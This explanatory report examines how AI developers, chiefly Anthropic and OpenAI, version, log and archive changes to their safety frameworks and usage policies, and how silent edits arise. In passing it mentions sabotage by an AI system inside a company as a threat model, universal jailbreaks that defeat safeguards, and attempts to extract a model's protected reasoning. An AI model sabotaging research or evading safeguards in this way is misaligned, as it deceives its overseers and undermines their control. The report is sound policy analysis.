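# How AI Developers Record Changes to Their Safety Policies: Versions, Changelogs and Archived Copies

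## What is a policy's version history, and what counts as a silent edit?

Companies that build large AI models publish rules about their own conduct and about what customers may do with the models, and they change those rules often. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists eight versions of its main safety policy between September 2023 and May 2026, half of them from 2026. The log at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the rules for people who use ChatGPT and the company's other products, has fourteen entries going back to February 2021. A version history is the public record of which texts have been in force, from when, and how each one differs from the one before it. Record-keeping varies between developers, and between documents from the same developer. Where the record is sparse, a company can change what it has promised without readers of its site knowing.

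### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and on the safeguards it will apply if a model proves dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Governments therefore rely on these policies, as do outside researchers who check whether companies ran the tests they said they would. If a company raises the level of danger that triggers safeguards without announcing it, the researchers will keep checking the company against the old rule.

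A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a developer's models. Businesses that have built a product on someone else's model have the most at stake. OpenAI warns that users who break its rules can lose access, so a business that misses a new prohibition could lose the model its product runs on.

A behaviour specification states how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) names employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as the Spec's readers, and argues that a public text helps people tell whether some odd behaviour is a bug or intended. This works only if the text stays the same or changes visibly. If a user complains about a behaviour and the developer then rewrites the relevant passage without recording the change, the behaviour looks as if it was always intended, and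 the user can no longer point to the text that showed it was a bug. OpenAI also argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. That holds only if the publisher records its changes, since anyone with the password can overwrite a web page.

The loosest of the four is the web page of commitments. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes how it is meeting the voluntary commitments it has made to governments and industry bodies. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on a website of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, answers most of its questions by referring to named sections of the Hub. The content of those answers therefore changes whenever Anthropic edits those sections, while the report is still dated April 2025. Some of the references no longer match the Hub's headings. One answer refers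 to a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", but by July 2026 the nearest heading was "Cybersecurity Safeguards". The new heading doesn't show whether the substance changed, but someone who follows the reference today is not reading the text that Anthropic submitted as its answer.

Consumer protection regulators have dealt with a similar problem. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned AI companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to loosen their data practices and tell customers only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to the terms. Its precedent is a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the seller of "Hooked on Phonics", which changed its privacy policy, without notifying customers, so that it could share their data. The warning concerns personal data, not safety tests, but the underlying complaint is the same, that people acted on one text and later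 found it had been replaced.

### The parts of a version history

Version numbers put a policy's texts in order, and a gap in the numbers is a sign that one is missing. By convention, a new first digit means a large rewrite, as when Anthropic went from 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026. But the developer decides how much to raise the number. Anthropic described version 2.2, which amended a single footnote, as a minor revision. A security specialist might disagree, because the amendment widened the group of insiders that the company's ASL-3 security standard (the protections it requires for its more dangerous models) does not have to defend against.

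A policy revision has a publication date, when the text appears, and an effective date, when it begins to apply. OpenAI logged the latest revision of its usage policies on 21 October 2026 and put it into force on 20 November. A revision can also take effect before it is published. Anthropic gave its staff an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework in February 2026 and posted it publicly in March. Neither the publication date nor the effective date describes the policy's content. A "last updated" line alone is even less informative, because each new date replaces the previous one and readers cannot count the revisions.

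A changelog is a dated list of revisions with a short description of each. The format comes from software, where the guide Keep a Changelog defines it as a curated list of notable changes. Someone has to choose which changes are notable, and for a safety policy that person works for the company the policy is meant to constrain. But a changelog can also explain a change, which a comparison of texts cannot do. GNU's *Change Log Concepts and Conventions*, guidance for programmers on a free-software project, asks for the overall idea of a change and the need for it, since neither is easy to recover from the altered lines. Some official rules now require changelogs too, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for the "why" of a change as well as the "how".

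A redline is a copy of the document that marks every word added or deleted since the previous version. Unlike a changelog, it doesn't select which changes to show, but it gives no reasons for them. It is also of little use after a major rewrite, because nearly every line is marked. Anthropic supplies redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its framework but not for 3.0, which was a rewrite. A diff is the same kind of comparison made by software. Anyone who has both texts can run one, whereas a reader of a redline has to trust that the company compared the right two documents.

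Readers need archived versions to compare a policy's wording independently. The text of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) still has its own address, with a notice that a newer version has replaced it and a link to the version before it. The page gives the old wording in full but doesn't show where it differs from the new one. How often a developer saves copies also matters. Anthropic (2024) preserved the Transparency Hub's commitments page as it stood on 19 November 2024, and has archived the page by half-year since 2025. If each archive is a single snapshot, a sentence added in February and removed in May may not appear in any of them.

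The last part of a version history is advance notice, the only part that helps readers before a change takes effect. OpenAI offers a sign-up form for people who want to hear about changes to its usage policies, and customers had thirty days to adapt or object before the latest revision took effect. But an email reaches only the people who signed up, and it serves as a record only if somebody keeps it.

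### One sentence, recorded five ways

Suppose a developer's safety framework says, "We will test our models for dangerous capabilities before every release." On 3 March the company publishes a new text, effective 1 April, that changes "before every release" to "before major releases". The kind of record the company keeps determines what a reader can find out about the change.

| Record | What the reader sees | What the reader learns |
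|---|---|---|
| A date alone | "Last updated 3 March" | Somebody touched the page. The company may have fixed a comma or dropped a test. |
| A vague changelog entry | "Clarified our testing language" | The testing section is the place to look, but it holds only the new wording. |
| A precise changelog entry | "We now test before major releases only; we used to test before every release" | The promise has shrunk. Other changes may have gone unlisted. |
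| A redline | A line through "every release", with "major releases" next to it | The exact words, plus every other edit in the document. No reason for any of them. |
| An archived copy | The whole of the old framework, without comment | Everything the redline would show, for a reader who suspects a change and runs a diff. |

A vague changelog entry is arguably worse than a date alone. A careful reader who sees only a date will be suspicious, but may be reassured by the word "clarified", which suggests that the promise hasn't changed. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI recorded an update "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". Readers can't tell from that entry which prohibitions changed, or whether any did.

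Even the precise entry does not define "major". A reader can use the redline to check whether the company added a definition elsewhere in the document. If it did not, the company decides case by case which releases are major, and the change loosens the policy more than the entry suggests.

The publication and effective dates matter here as well. Suppose the developer ships a small, untested update to a model on 20 March, when the new text is already on the website but the old promise still applies. The company has broken that promise, but it would not have done so if it had shipped the update on 2 April, when the new text was in effect. To establish the breach a year later, an outsider needs both the effective date and the archived copy.

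In practice, one part of a version history can make up for gaps in another. In its entry for version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic explains two changes with some care and then mentions "smaller edits for style and clarity" elsewhere in the policy. That last remark would be vague on its own, but Anthropic published a redline next to the entry, so anyone willing to spend the time can check whether each smaller edit changed only the style.

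### What makes an edit silent

A silent edit is a change of substance that the developer's own record does not disclose. The nearest established idea is the "stealth correction" in science publishing. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a change to a published article made "without providing a correction note or any other indicator" that the article had been altered, and reports 131 affected articles. This definition is broader than that of a silent edit because it includes changes of any size, but narrower because it may exclude changes marked only by a new "last updated" date or a vague entry, each of which is an indicator of sorts. The invented developer's edit would still be silent with either one, because a reader could not learn from it that some tests are gone.

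An edit is hard to classify when the developer archives the old version but adds no changelog entry. The evidence is on the developer's own site, but only someone who already suspects a change will find it. Such an edit is probably best classed as silent but recoverable.

An undisclosed edit counts as silent only if it changes the policy's substance, not just its style. A change is substantive if it gives people who rely on the text reason to act differently, or if they could hold the developer to something different afterwards. By this test, replacing "every" with "major" is substantive and fixing a typo is not, but many edits are harder to classify. W3C's *Process2014 Regresses Editorial Revision of RECs* (2015) records a dispute within the web standards body over whether the boundary between "editorial" and "substantive" changes was clear enough to attach different procedures to each.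 Anthropic's version 3.1 revised a threshold that the earlier text had set at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers could take that to mean a doubling of either overall progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning and said that the substance had not significantly changed, but the threshold did change for anyone who had read it the second way. Anthropic disclosed the change, so the edit was not silent, but the case is a reason not to let the developer's own label decide what counts as style.

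An openly announced weakening is not a silent edit, even if one considers it a serious retreat. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, criticises Anthropic for dropping, in version 3.0, its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic had announced a comprehensive rewrite, linked to its reasons and kept the old version online, and its chief scientist discussed the decision with *TIME*. However, Anthropic's short dated entry for 3.0 mentions the new safety roadmaps and risk reports but not the pause, so someone who read only that entry would have missed the main point. A silent edit can also make a usage policy stricter, which can put a customer's product in violation without notice.

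Archived copies can expose a silent edit but not prevent one. Open Terms Archive, a project that stores copies of online services' terms, has checked the terms of twelve generative AI providers twice a day since November 2025. With such copies, an outsider can prove that a company changed its text, but the company still hasn't told readers of its own site.

Stealth corrections also tend to be discovered late and inconsistently. In a follow-up paper, *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026) added 32 cases to their list and warned that they had probably found only a small minority, since most cases surface when someone happens to notice that two copies of an article differ. In some of the new cases, the publisher Elsevier had replaced images without notice. Elsevier retracted the articles between four and twelve months after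 the replacements came to light. It had earlier stated that it does not correct articles without a formal notice.

Aquarius and colleagues propose to prevent silent edits with a publishing system that automatically and publicly logs every change to an article. A changelog that a company writes by hand is weaker, because it works only when someone at the company decides to add an entry. Anthropic has promised to log all further changes to its safety framework, both on the web page and in the document. Critics can hold the company to this promise, and it probably makes silent edits less tempting, but it does not make them impossible.

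## How do developers record changes to their safety frameworks?

Anthropic has probably kept the fullest public record of changes to a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until 2026 the policy tied levels of model capability to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced most of that structure with a roadmap of safety goals and a series of public reports on risk. Anthropic describes each revision on a web page and in a changelog at the back of the policy's PDF, but the two descriptions do not always match.

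### The web page and its list of versions

Anthropic's page on its safety policy opens with a list of versions, newest first. Each line has a version number, an effective date and a link to the full text, and some also link to a redline. Dated entries follow, but only some concern the policy's wording. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic used one to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

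The "last updated" date on Anthropic's page is a poor guide to when the policy last changed, because the page serves several purposes. The date was 2 December 2026 when the newest listed version was still 3.4, in effect since 8 July. The version list tracks only the PDFs, so it doesn't record changes to the text around it. For example, the page's subtitle was about emerging threats from powerful models in July, but by December it was "A voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". This is hardly a change of substance, since Anthropic had already called the policy voluntary in February.

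An archive like this is useful only if the linked files stay the same, and the file names offer some reassurance. Each is a string of forty hexadecimal characters, the length of a SHA-1 hash, which is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the names are such hashes, an altered PDF would get a different address. Anthropic could still update the list to link to the new file, but anyone who had kept the old link could discover the change.

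The table covers every version on the list up to early December 2026, with Anthropic's own account of each change in condensed form.

| Version | Effective date | Stated change | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | Not applicable |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A more flexible approach, with new capability thresholds, testing processes and internal governance | No |
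| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two; general promise to revisit thresholds | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders both excluded from the ASL-3 Security Standard | Yes |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Comprehensive rewrite, introducing safety roadmaps and risk reports | No |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause; use of internal feedback on risk reports | Yes |
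| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, may request external reviews, approves the reviewers and gets regular briefings | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new approach to risk updates between reports; terminology | Yes |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; three further changes to the reports and their review | Yes |

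Anthropic released the second version of its safety policy nearly thirteen months after the first. After version 3.0, it made four amendments in four and a half months and had made no more by early December. Small, frequent revisions are easier to follow than rare, large ones if each has a redline, and every revision since 3.1 has had one.

In mid-2026 the list still had no redline for version 2.1. This gap is harder to explain than the one at the 3.0 rewrite, because Anthropic described 2.1 as a set of minor updates, so a redline would probably have been short. Readers can make their own from the two PDFs, which is worth doing because the web page's summary of 2.1 is incomplete.

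### The changelog inside the PDF

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ends with a changelog that goes back to version 1.0, and later PDFs repeat the old entries before adding new ones. This repetition is a safeguard because readers can compare the dated copies to see whether an old entry has changed. If Anthropic reworded an old entry on the web page, the page would not show the change. The 2026 rewrite kept the entries for 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 almost word for word, with minor differences such as "Board" where the older copies have "Board of Directors".

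In the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic lists eleven items as the most notable changes, so there may be others. Most items give both the old rule and the new one. For example, the interval between full assessments of a model went from three months to six. The headings are less reliable than the text under them. Under a heading about clarifying security threat models, Anthropic also reports removing a commitment. Its ASL-2 security standard, the baseline for ordinary models, no longer required protection against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its outputs, or against "scaled attacks". Anthropic gave the reason that models at this level had not reached dangerous capabilities, but a reader who only skimmed the headings for weakened commitments would miss the removal.

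The web entry for the same day has no such list. Instead, Anthropic used it to admit four cases in which it had fallen short of version 1.0:

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy, although one reading of the policy required a policy update first.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts.
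- In one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin, that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is short. In three of the four, it responded partly by changing the policy: it doubled the testing interval to six months, resolved the ambiguity about the tasks and gave up the specific buffer. In the PDF changelog, Anthropic explains that testing every three months had forced teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. That may well be right, but the PDF does not mention that Anthropic had just missed the three-month interval, and the web page leaves out most of the eleven changes.

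### What Anthropic has promised to record

A version history is more dependable if the company has bound itself to keep one.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on version 2.0, quotes a clause in which Anthropic committed to publish each new version before any changes took effect and to record any differences in a change log. The clause was still there in version 2.2. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a slightly weaker clause, under which the company will publish a new text "prior to or on" its effective date, so same-day publication is now enough. The changelog doesn't mention this difference, which was probably introduced in the 3.0 rewrite.

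Even under the older promise, readers could not easily have checked whether a version went up a week early or on the day it took effect, because the web page gives an effective date for each version but no separate publication date.

In April 2026, Anthropic promised on its web page to log all further changes both there and in the policy PDF. The policy itself, which the company's board has to approve, includes only the promise to log changes in the PDF. The policy also commits Anthropic to keeping the current version on its website. Anthropic publishes old versions and redlines too, but the governance clause does not require this.

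Anthropic's policy calls for an outside reviewer to assess, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, which could include publishing on time and logging changes to the policy. Staff can also report suspected breaches anonymously.

### Two accounts of one revision

Version 3.1 was the first update to Anthropic's safety policy after the company promised to log every change both on its web page and in the PDF, and the two logs differ. The web page lists two main changes, while the PDF lists three. The additional change concerns how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports. The web page doesn't mention it, unless the unspecified "smaller edits" include it.

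The logs also differ on how much the threshold for AI research changed. In the PDF, Anthropic called the revisions "mostly clarificatory" but added that the revision to this threshold involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its underlying intent. The web entry leaves out that qualification, so a reader who relied on it would have had little reason to open the redline.

The two logs had also differed a year earlier, for version 2.1. In both, Anthropic listed a new general commitment to reconsider the capability thresholds whenever it moves up to a new set of safeguards. Only in the PDF did it state that this replaced an older commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic argued that the older rule added needless complexity because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The argument is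 reasonable, but people who read only the web page could not assess it because the page did not mention that a commitment had been removed.

The record has improved since. The entries for 3.2 and 3.3 are nearly identical in both places.

### Version 2.2 and the excluded insiders

Version 2.2 amended only one footnote, so it is easy to see what each kind of record contributes. The footnote concerns the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and all that a thief needs to run it) against theft. The standard used to explicitly exclude only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excludes insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised. Both logs record this change clearly and quote the old phrase.

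The PDF changelog gives reasons that the web entry omits. The weapons risk that triggers the standard depends on large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board, than through theft. It also thought that too few employees were capable of stealing a model to affect the risk much. For the threshold on automated AI research, the main danger was sabotage by an AI system inside the company, which requires no theft. One could object that a single employee who leaked the weights would give everyone a copy without safeguards.

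Neither log defines "sophisticated insider". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines the term in a footnote as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access. The definition depends only on access, although the term suggests unusual skill. An employee of ordinary skill who may request access therefore falls outside the standard, and depending on Anthropic's internal rules, that could be a large group.

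The definitions also overlap. Anthropic still promises robust controls against "basic" insider risk, which comes from people who have neither persistent nor time-limited access. Someone who could request access but has not done so seems to fit both definitions. The main text still lists internal employees among the groups the standard covers. Readers can learn which employees it excludes only from the footnote, either in the policy or in the redline, which marks the changed words in place.

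In an older entry on the web page, from October 2024, Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3 security, including a programme against insider threats and controls that would remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights. It called these plans non-binding, so the 2025 footnote did not break a promise. But the plans show that Anthropic was already considering the same group of people when it planned the standard, and the entry for version 2.2 does not mention the earlier entry.

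Version 2.2, which narrowed the standard, took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's stated reasons address whether the wider protection was necessary, but not whether the company could have provided it in time. Anthropic did not mention the coming release in either log, so an outsider can see the connection only by comparing the policy's dates with the company's product announcements.

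### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0, the largest revision, has one of the shortest entries in the PDF changelog. One of its two sentences calls the version a comprehensive rewrite, and the other refers readers to a blog post for a summary. Anthropic describes the post as covering "some of the thinking behind the changes". Neither the changelog nor the web entry mentions that version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces back to the first version.

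A changelog that links to a post explaining the changes is a weaker record than one that describes them itself. The post is not part of the PDF, so saving a copy of the policy does not save the explanation. If the post moved or changed, the changelog would show only that the policy was rewritten.

Versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* are organized so differently that a reader cannot find the replacement for an old rule just by looking in the same place. The contents page of version 2.2 lists capability thresholds, testing, safeguards and the conditions for restricting a model, in that order. Version 3.0 (2026) has sections on recommendations for the whole industry, the safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

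Some terms changed meaning between versions. In version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an AI Safety Level (ASL) could refer to a model as well as to its safeguards. Version 2.0 restricted the term to safeguards, and the changelog records this. By version 3.4, Anthropic was using ASLs only for the protections it maintains on existing models, because it had decided that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future ones. An appendix explains this change, but the changelog does not. Anyone comparing what "ASL-3" required in different years has to check the definition in each version.

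People still argued publicly about the rewrite. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes, along with a separate compliance framework, as necessary for flexibility. His critics had been able to find the dropped commitments by reading the policy because the old PDFs were available.

### One threshold through the versions

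Readers can learn more from the log by following a single rule through it. In version 2.0, Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it split this threshold into two levels in version 2.1. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The higher level, AI R&D-5, required a dramatic acceleration in "effective compute", a measure that combines training computation with improvements in method.

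Anthropic set a numerical threshold for the higher level. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms were equivalent to a further 2.8 times a year, and that improvements made after training were equivalent to roughly another 3 times. Multiplied together, these come to about 35 times a year. A model would cross the threshold if two years of such growth took place, or looked set to take place, in one year. Two years of growth at that rate is 35 squared, or 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

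In a web entry dated 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had concluded Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower level, AI R&D-4. But it was finding this level increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. A rewrite on that scale surely took longer than two weeks to prepare, and the entries do not link the two events. Still, the dated log shows that Anthropic replaced its thresholds while it was struggling to apply one of them.

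Version 3.1 settled that the threshold concerned overall progress in AI capabilities. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research twice as fast as it would otherwise be but a growing shortage of chips cancelled out the gain, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the two effects might continue to offset each other, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

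A critic might reply that AI responsible for half of all progress is dangerous however fast overall progress is. The entry at least gives readers enough information to make that objection, because it describes the hard case, the decision and the reason, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also openly records a reduction in internal transparency. Fully unredacted risk reports now go to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all regular-clearance staff were to get them, because some information is too sensitive to circulate that widely in a growing company.

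Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had described a change to another threshold in much less detail. In the entry for version 3.3, the company wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers have to check the redline to find out whether the threshold rose or fell.

### Rules outside the policy's text

Even a complete log of the wording would not capture every change to the policy, because the way it is applied can change while the text stays the same. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide how to read any unintentionally ambiguous text, and Anthropic would aim to clarify it in the next update.

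The weapons threshold in versions 2.1 and 2.2 also depended on an unpublished list of the specific capabilities that would lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic treated the list as sensitive but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes. It also committed to keeping the list up to date. Adding or removing a capability could have changed when the safeguards applied, without a new version of the policy.

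Since version 3.0, more of Anthropic's promises have moved into companion documents that have their own records. The safety roadmap has an archive for goals that Anthropic has completed or "meaningfully modified". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of one goal, set on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027. The company wanted an in-house method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

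For a single commitment, this is a better record than a changelog entry because the original wording, the deadline and the outcome are on one page, so readers can judge the outcome against Anthropic's original aim. The word "meaningfully" is a weakness because Anthropic decides which modifications qualify, though it also lists all changes to its goals on the roadmap itself. Changes to the roadmap do not raise the policy's version number. In April 2026, Anthropic replaced one goal with more detailed ones and completed another. It reported this on the web page beside version 3.1 but not in the PDF changelog.

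Anthropic also records policy changes in its risk reports. The August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section of about three pages on changes to the policy since the previous report, including both revised thresholds. This section is useful to a reader who checks every few months and wants to see the combined effect of several amendments, which the version-by-version log does not show.

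The policy on reporting breaches, which protects employees who suspect that Anthropic has broken its own rules, has the weakest record. Anthropic explained in the entry for its public release on 24 March 2026 that the update widened the reporting channels, let staff make informal inquiries about possible violations and brought the policy into line with version 3.0. The entry has no version number, redline or exact date for the internal release in February. Staff worked for several weeks under rules that the public could not see. In July, the page's list of prior versions covered only the scaling policy, so an employee in a later dispute about events in January 2026 could not use it to find the text that applied then.

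### Other developers' frameworks up to late 2025

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and followed it in April 2025 with a text labelled version 2. It never labelled a text version 1, so none is missing. Version 2 has an appendix of changes, which makes OpenAI's practice closer to Anthropic's than most developers' is. In an extensive revision, OpenAI reduced four levels of risk to two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a category under the framework. OpenAI published no versions in between, so the appendix has to cover sixteen months of changes, and a reader who wants the exact differences still has to compare the two documents.

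Google DeepMind numbered its Frontier Safety Framework from the start, with version 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025 and 3.0 in September 2025. It explained the revisions in blog posts. The post for version 3.0, for example, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in dangerous situations. A post has more room for reasons than a changelog entry, but companies write posts as announcements, which tend to give more attention to what is new than to what was removed. Each post also covers only one revision, so readers who want the full history have to combine several.

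xAI issued a draft framework in February 2025 and said that it would publish a revised version within three months. The revised version came out in August, about three months late, and xAI identified it by date and not by number. Calling the first text a draft warned readers that it would change. It also made it harder to say what the company was committed to in the meantime.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025. First versions have no changes to record, so they showed less about how the three companies would handle revisions. At that point, probably none of the six matched Anthropic's combination of a running log, redlines and a public list of old versions. Revisions in 2026 may have changed the comparison, especially since new laws have given companies more reasons to rewrite these documents.

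## How do developers record changes to their usage policies?

OpenAI began logging changes to its usage rules in February 2021, two and a half years before Anthropic published its first safety framework. The changelog has no version numbers or marked-up text showing edits, so its value depends on how well OpenAI describes each change.

### Fourteen entries in under six years

In the first entry, OpenAI "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". A developer building a tweet generator could tell immediately that the change affected them. Two entries from autumn 2022 are even more useful because they give both the old rule and the new one. In October, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to wait for approval after submitting an app, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their apps at all.

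Some early entries are less helpful. For example, "Refactored into 'App Review'", from March 2022, means little to anyone who didn't already know the page. But most at least mention a kind of product or a step in a procedure.

The entries became more general from 2024. In January 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had made the policies "clearer", with more guidance for particular services, but did not mention that it had removed a ban on military use. The January 2025 entry on "applicable laws" was just as vague, and in October 2025 OpenAI wrote only of "a universal set of policies". The October entry doesn't mention advice, but the law firm Baker Donelson, in its client note *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, treated the revision as an update to OpenAI's position on professional advice, with consequences for health care, law, finance and insurance.

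The gaps between entries also grew. The first ten entries were 80 days apart on average, and never more than 145. The last four each came 273 to 385 days after the previous one, with an average of 336. Each of these later entries therefore covered about eleven months of changes rather than eleven weeks, but until 2026 they were no longer than the early ones.

OpenAI may have changed its rules less often after 2023, or it may have stopped logging small edits. It certainly makes some edits without logging them. Databricks, a data company, keeps two printouts of the page on its documentation site, and they differ by one word. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI held people accountable for "appropriate use" of its services, and by 7 November the phrase was "inappropriate use". The rest of the sentence made the meaning clear in both versions.

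ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks AI companies' terms, has followed the page since 11 May 2026. It recorded a change to the language menu in May and to one sentence in June, but its public summary does not describe the June change. Between 29 June and 26 July, it found only that OpenAI had replaced straight apostrophes with curly ones in the changelog. Apart from such details, the thirteen older entries read the same in late 2026 as in the 2025 printouts, so OpenAI does not seem to have rewritten its log over that year.

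OpenAI dated the October 2025 entry to the 29th, when the new rules took effect, although the entry was already on the page on the 3rd. It dated the 2026 entry to the day of publication. The 357 days between the last two entries therefore run from an effective date to a publication date, while the two effective dates are 387 days apart. The difference is small, but the log doesn't show when OpenAI first told customers about the 2025 rules.

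### The revision of October and November 2026

When OpenAI published its latest revision on 21 October 2026, it also put a summary in its help centre. The summary, *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), has four bullet points that closely follow the log entry and a reminder that the previous version would remain in effect until 20 November. OpenAI's sign-up form for email notices, *Subscribe to receive policy update notifications*, has fields for a name, an email address and a company.

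Some details of the new rules were in neither the policy nor the summary. The rules require approval for "model-access intermediaries", meaning services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), published the next day, reports that OpenAI's examples include model routers and AI gateways, and that approved services must look into suspected misuse and align their enforcement. A company that runs a router would want to see those examples before deciding whether the rule applied to it.

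When the new rules took effect, OpenAI changed the help-centre article to the past tense, retitled it and added a link to the previous version. The policy page also has one next to the effective date, so readers can compare the texts. The table lists the main differences.

| Subject | Rules from October 2025 | Rules from November 2026 | Changelog entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training other models | No section on it | Customers may not use outputs as training data, feedback or filters for substitutes for OpenAI's models, even if someone else trains the model | Named, as a clarification |
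| Children and teens | One list of eight banned uses | Separate lists for sexual exploitation and for teenagers' use of products; sextortion named | Named, as a clarification |
| High-stakes uses | Human review of automated "decisions" in thirteen listed areas | Human review of automated "actions", including transactions and submissions; the areas are now examples | Named, as a clarification |
| Government work | Approval needed for national security and intelligence | Approval needed for law enforcement too; OpenAI's national security principles apply | Named |
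| Intermediaries | No rule | Approval needed | Named |
| Licensed advice | No "provision" of tailored advice without a licensed professional | No building or offering of AI tools that give others such advice without one; no suggestion that the AI has credentials | Not named |
| Exceptions | No general provision | OpenAI may exempt specific partners case by case | Not named |
| Models' reasoning | General ban on circumventing safeguards | Specific ban on attempts to extract "protected reasoning" | Not named |

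This is the most informative entry in years. It covers five of the eight subjects, and a customer who read it would know which parts of the page to check. But it uses the word "clarify" for a change that could require some customers to change their products. Suppose a company's AI agent fills in and submits visa applications. Under the old rules, the company could argue that submitting a form is not a "decision". The new rules mention submissions explicitly and list migration as a sensitive area, so an agent that submits applications without human review is probably in breach. Even if OpenAI always read the rule that way, the company now has a reason to change its product.

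The word "clarify" is easier to defend for the training restrictions, because the help-centre summary calls them existing restrictions, which suggests that they already applied through other terms. The whole section would still have been new to customers who knew only the old usage policy.

The most important omission is the provision on exceptions. OpenAI may now grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions", after weighing the partner, the use and the safeguards. The old policy had a similar provision only for national security and intelligence work. A reader of that policy would have assumed that the bans applied to everyone, although OpenAI could arguably already waive its own rules by contract. OpenAI does not promise in the new policy to publish the exceptions, so it could change what a partner may do without changing the public text.

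OpenAI also did not mention the new wording on licensed advice in either entry, unless it counts this among the "high-stakes uses". The old wording could be read as covering someone who asks ChatGPT for help with their own lease. The new rule is aimed at people who build or offer tools for others, so it is looser for ordinary users, but it is stricter for businesses because it bans implying that an AI has credentials. Baker Donelson had singled out this rule a year earlier.

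Like Anthropic's safety framework, OpenAI's revised usage policy depends partly on another document. OpenAI now requires government customers to follow its Principles for National Security Partnerships, but the usage policy doesn't commit the company to logging changes to those principles.

### How far back OpenAI's old texts go

The link to a previous version seems to date from autumn 2025. The 3 October printout has this link at the top of the page, along with a link to a help-centre article about the changes. Both links were gone by 7 November, nine days after the new rules took effect.

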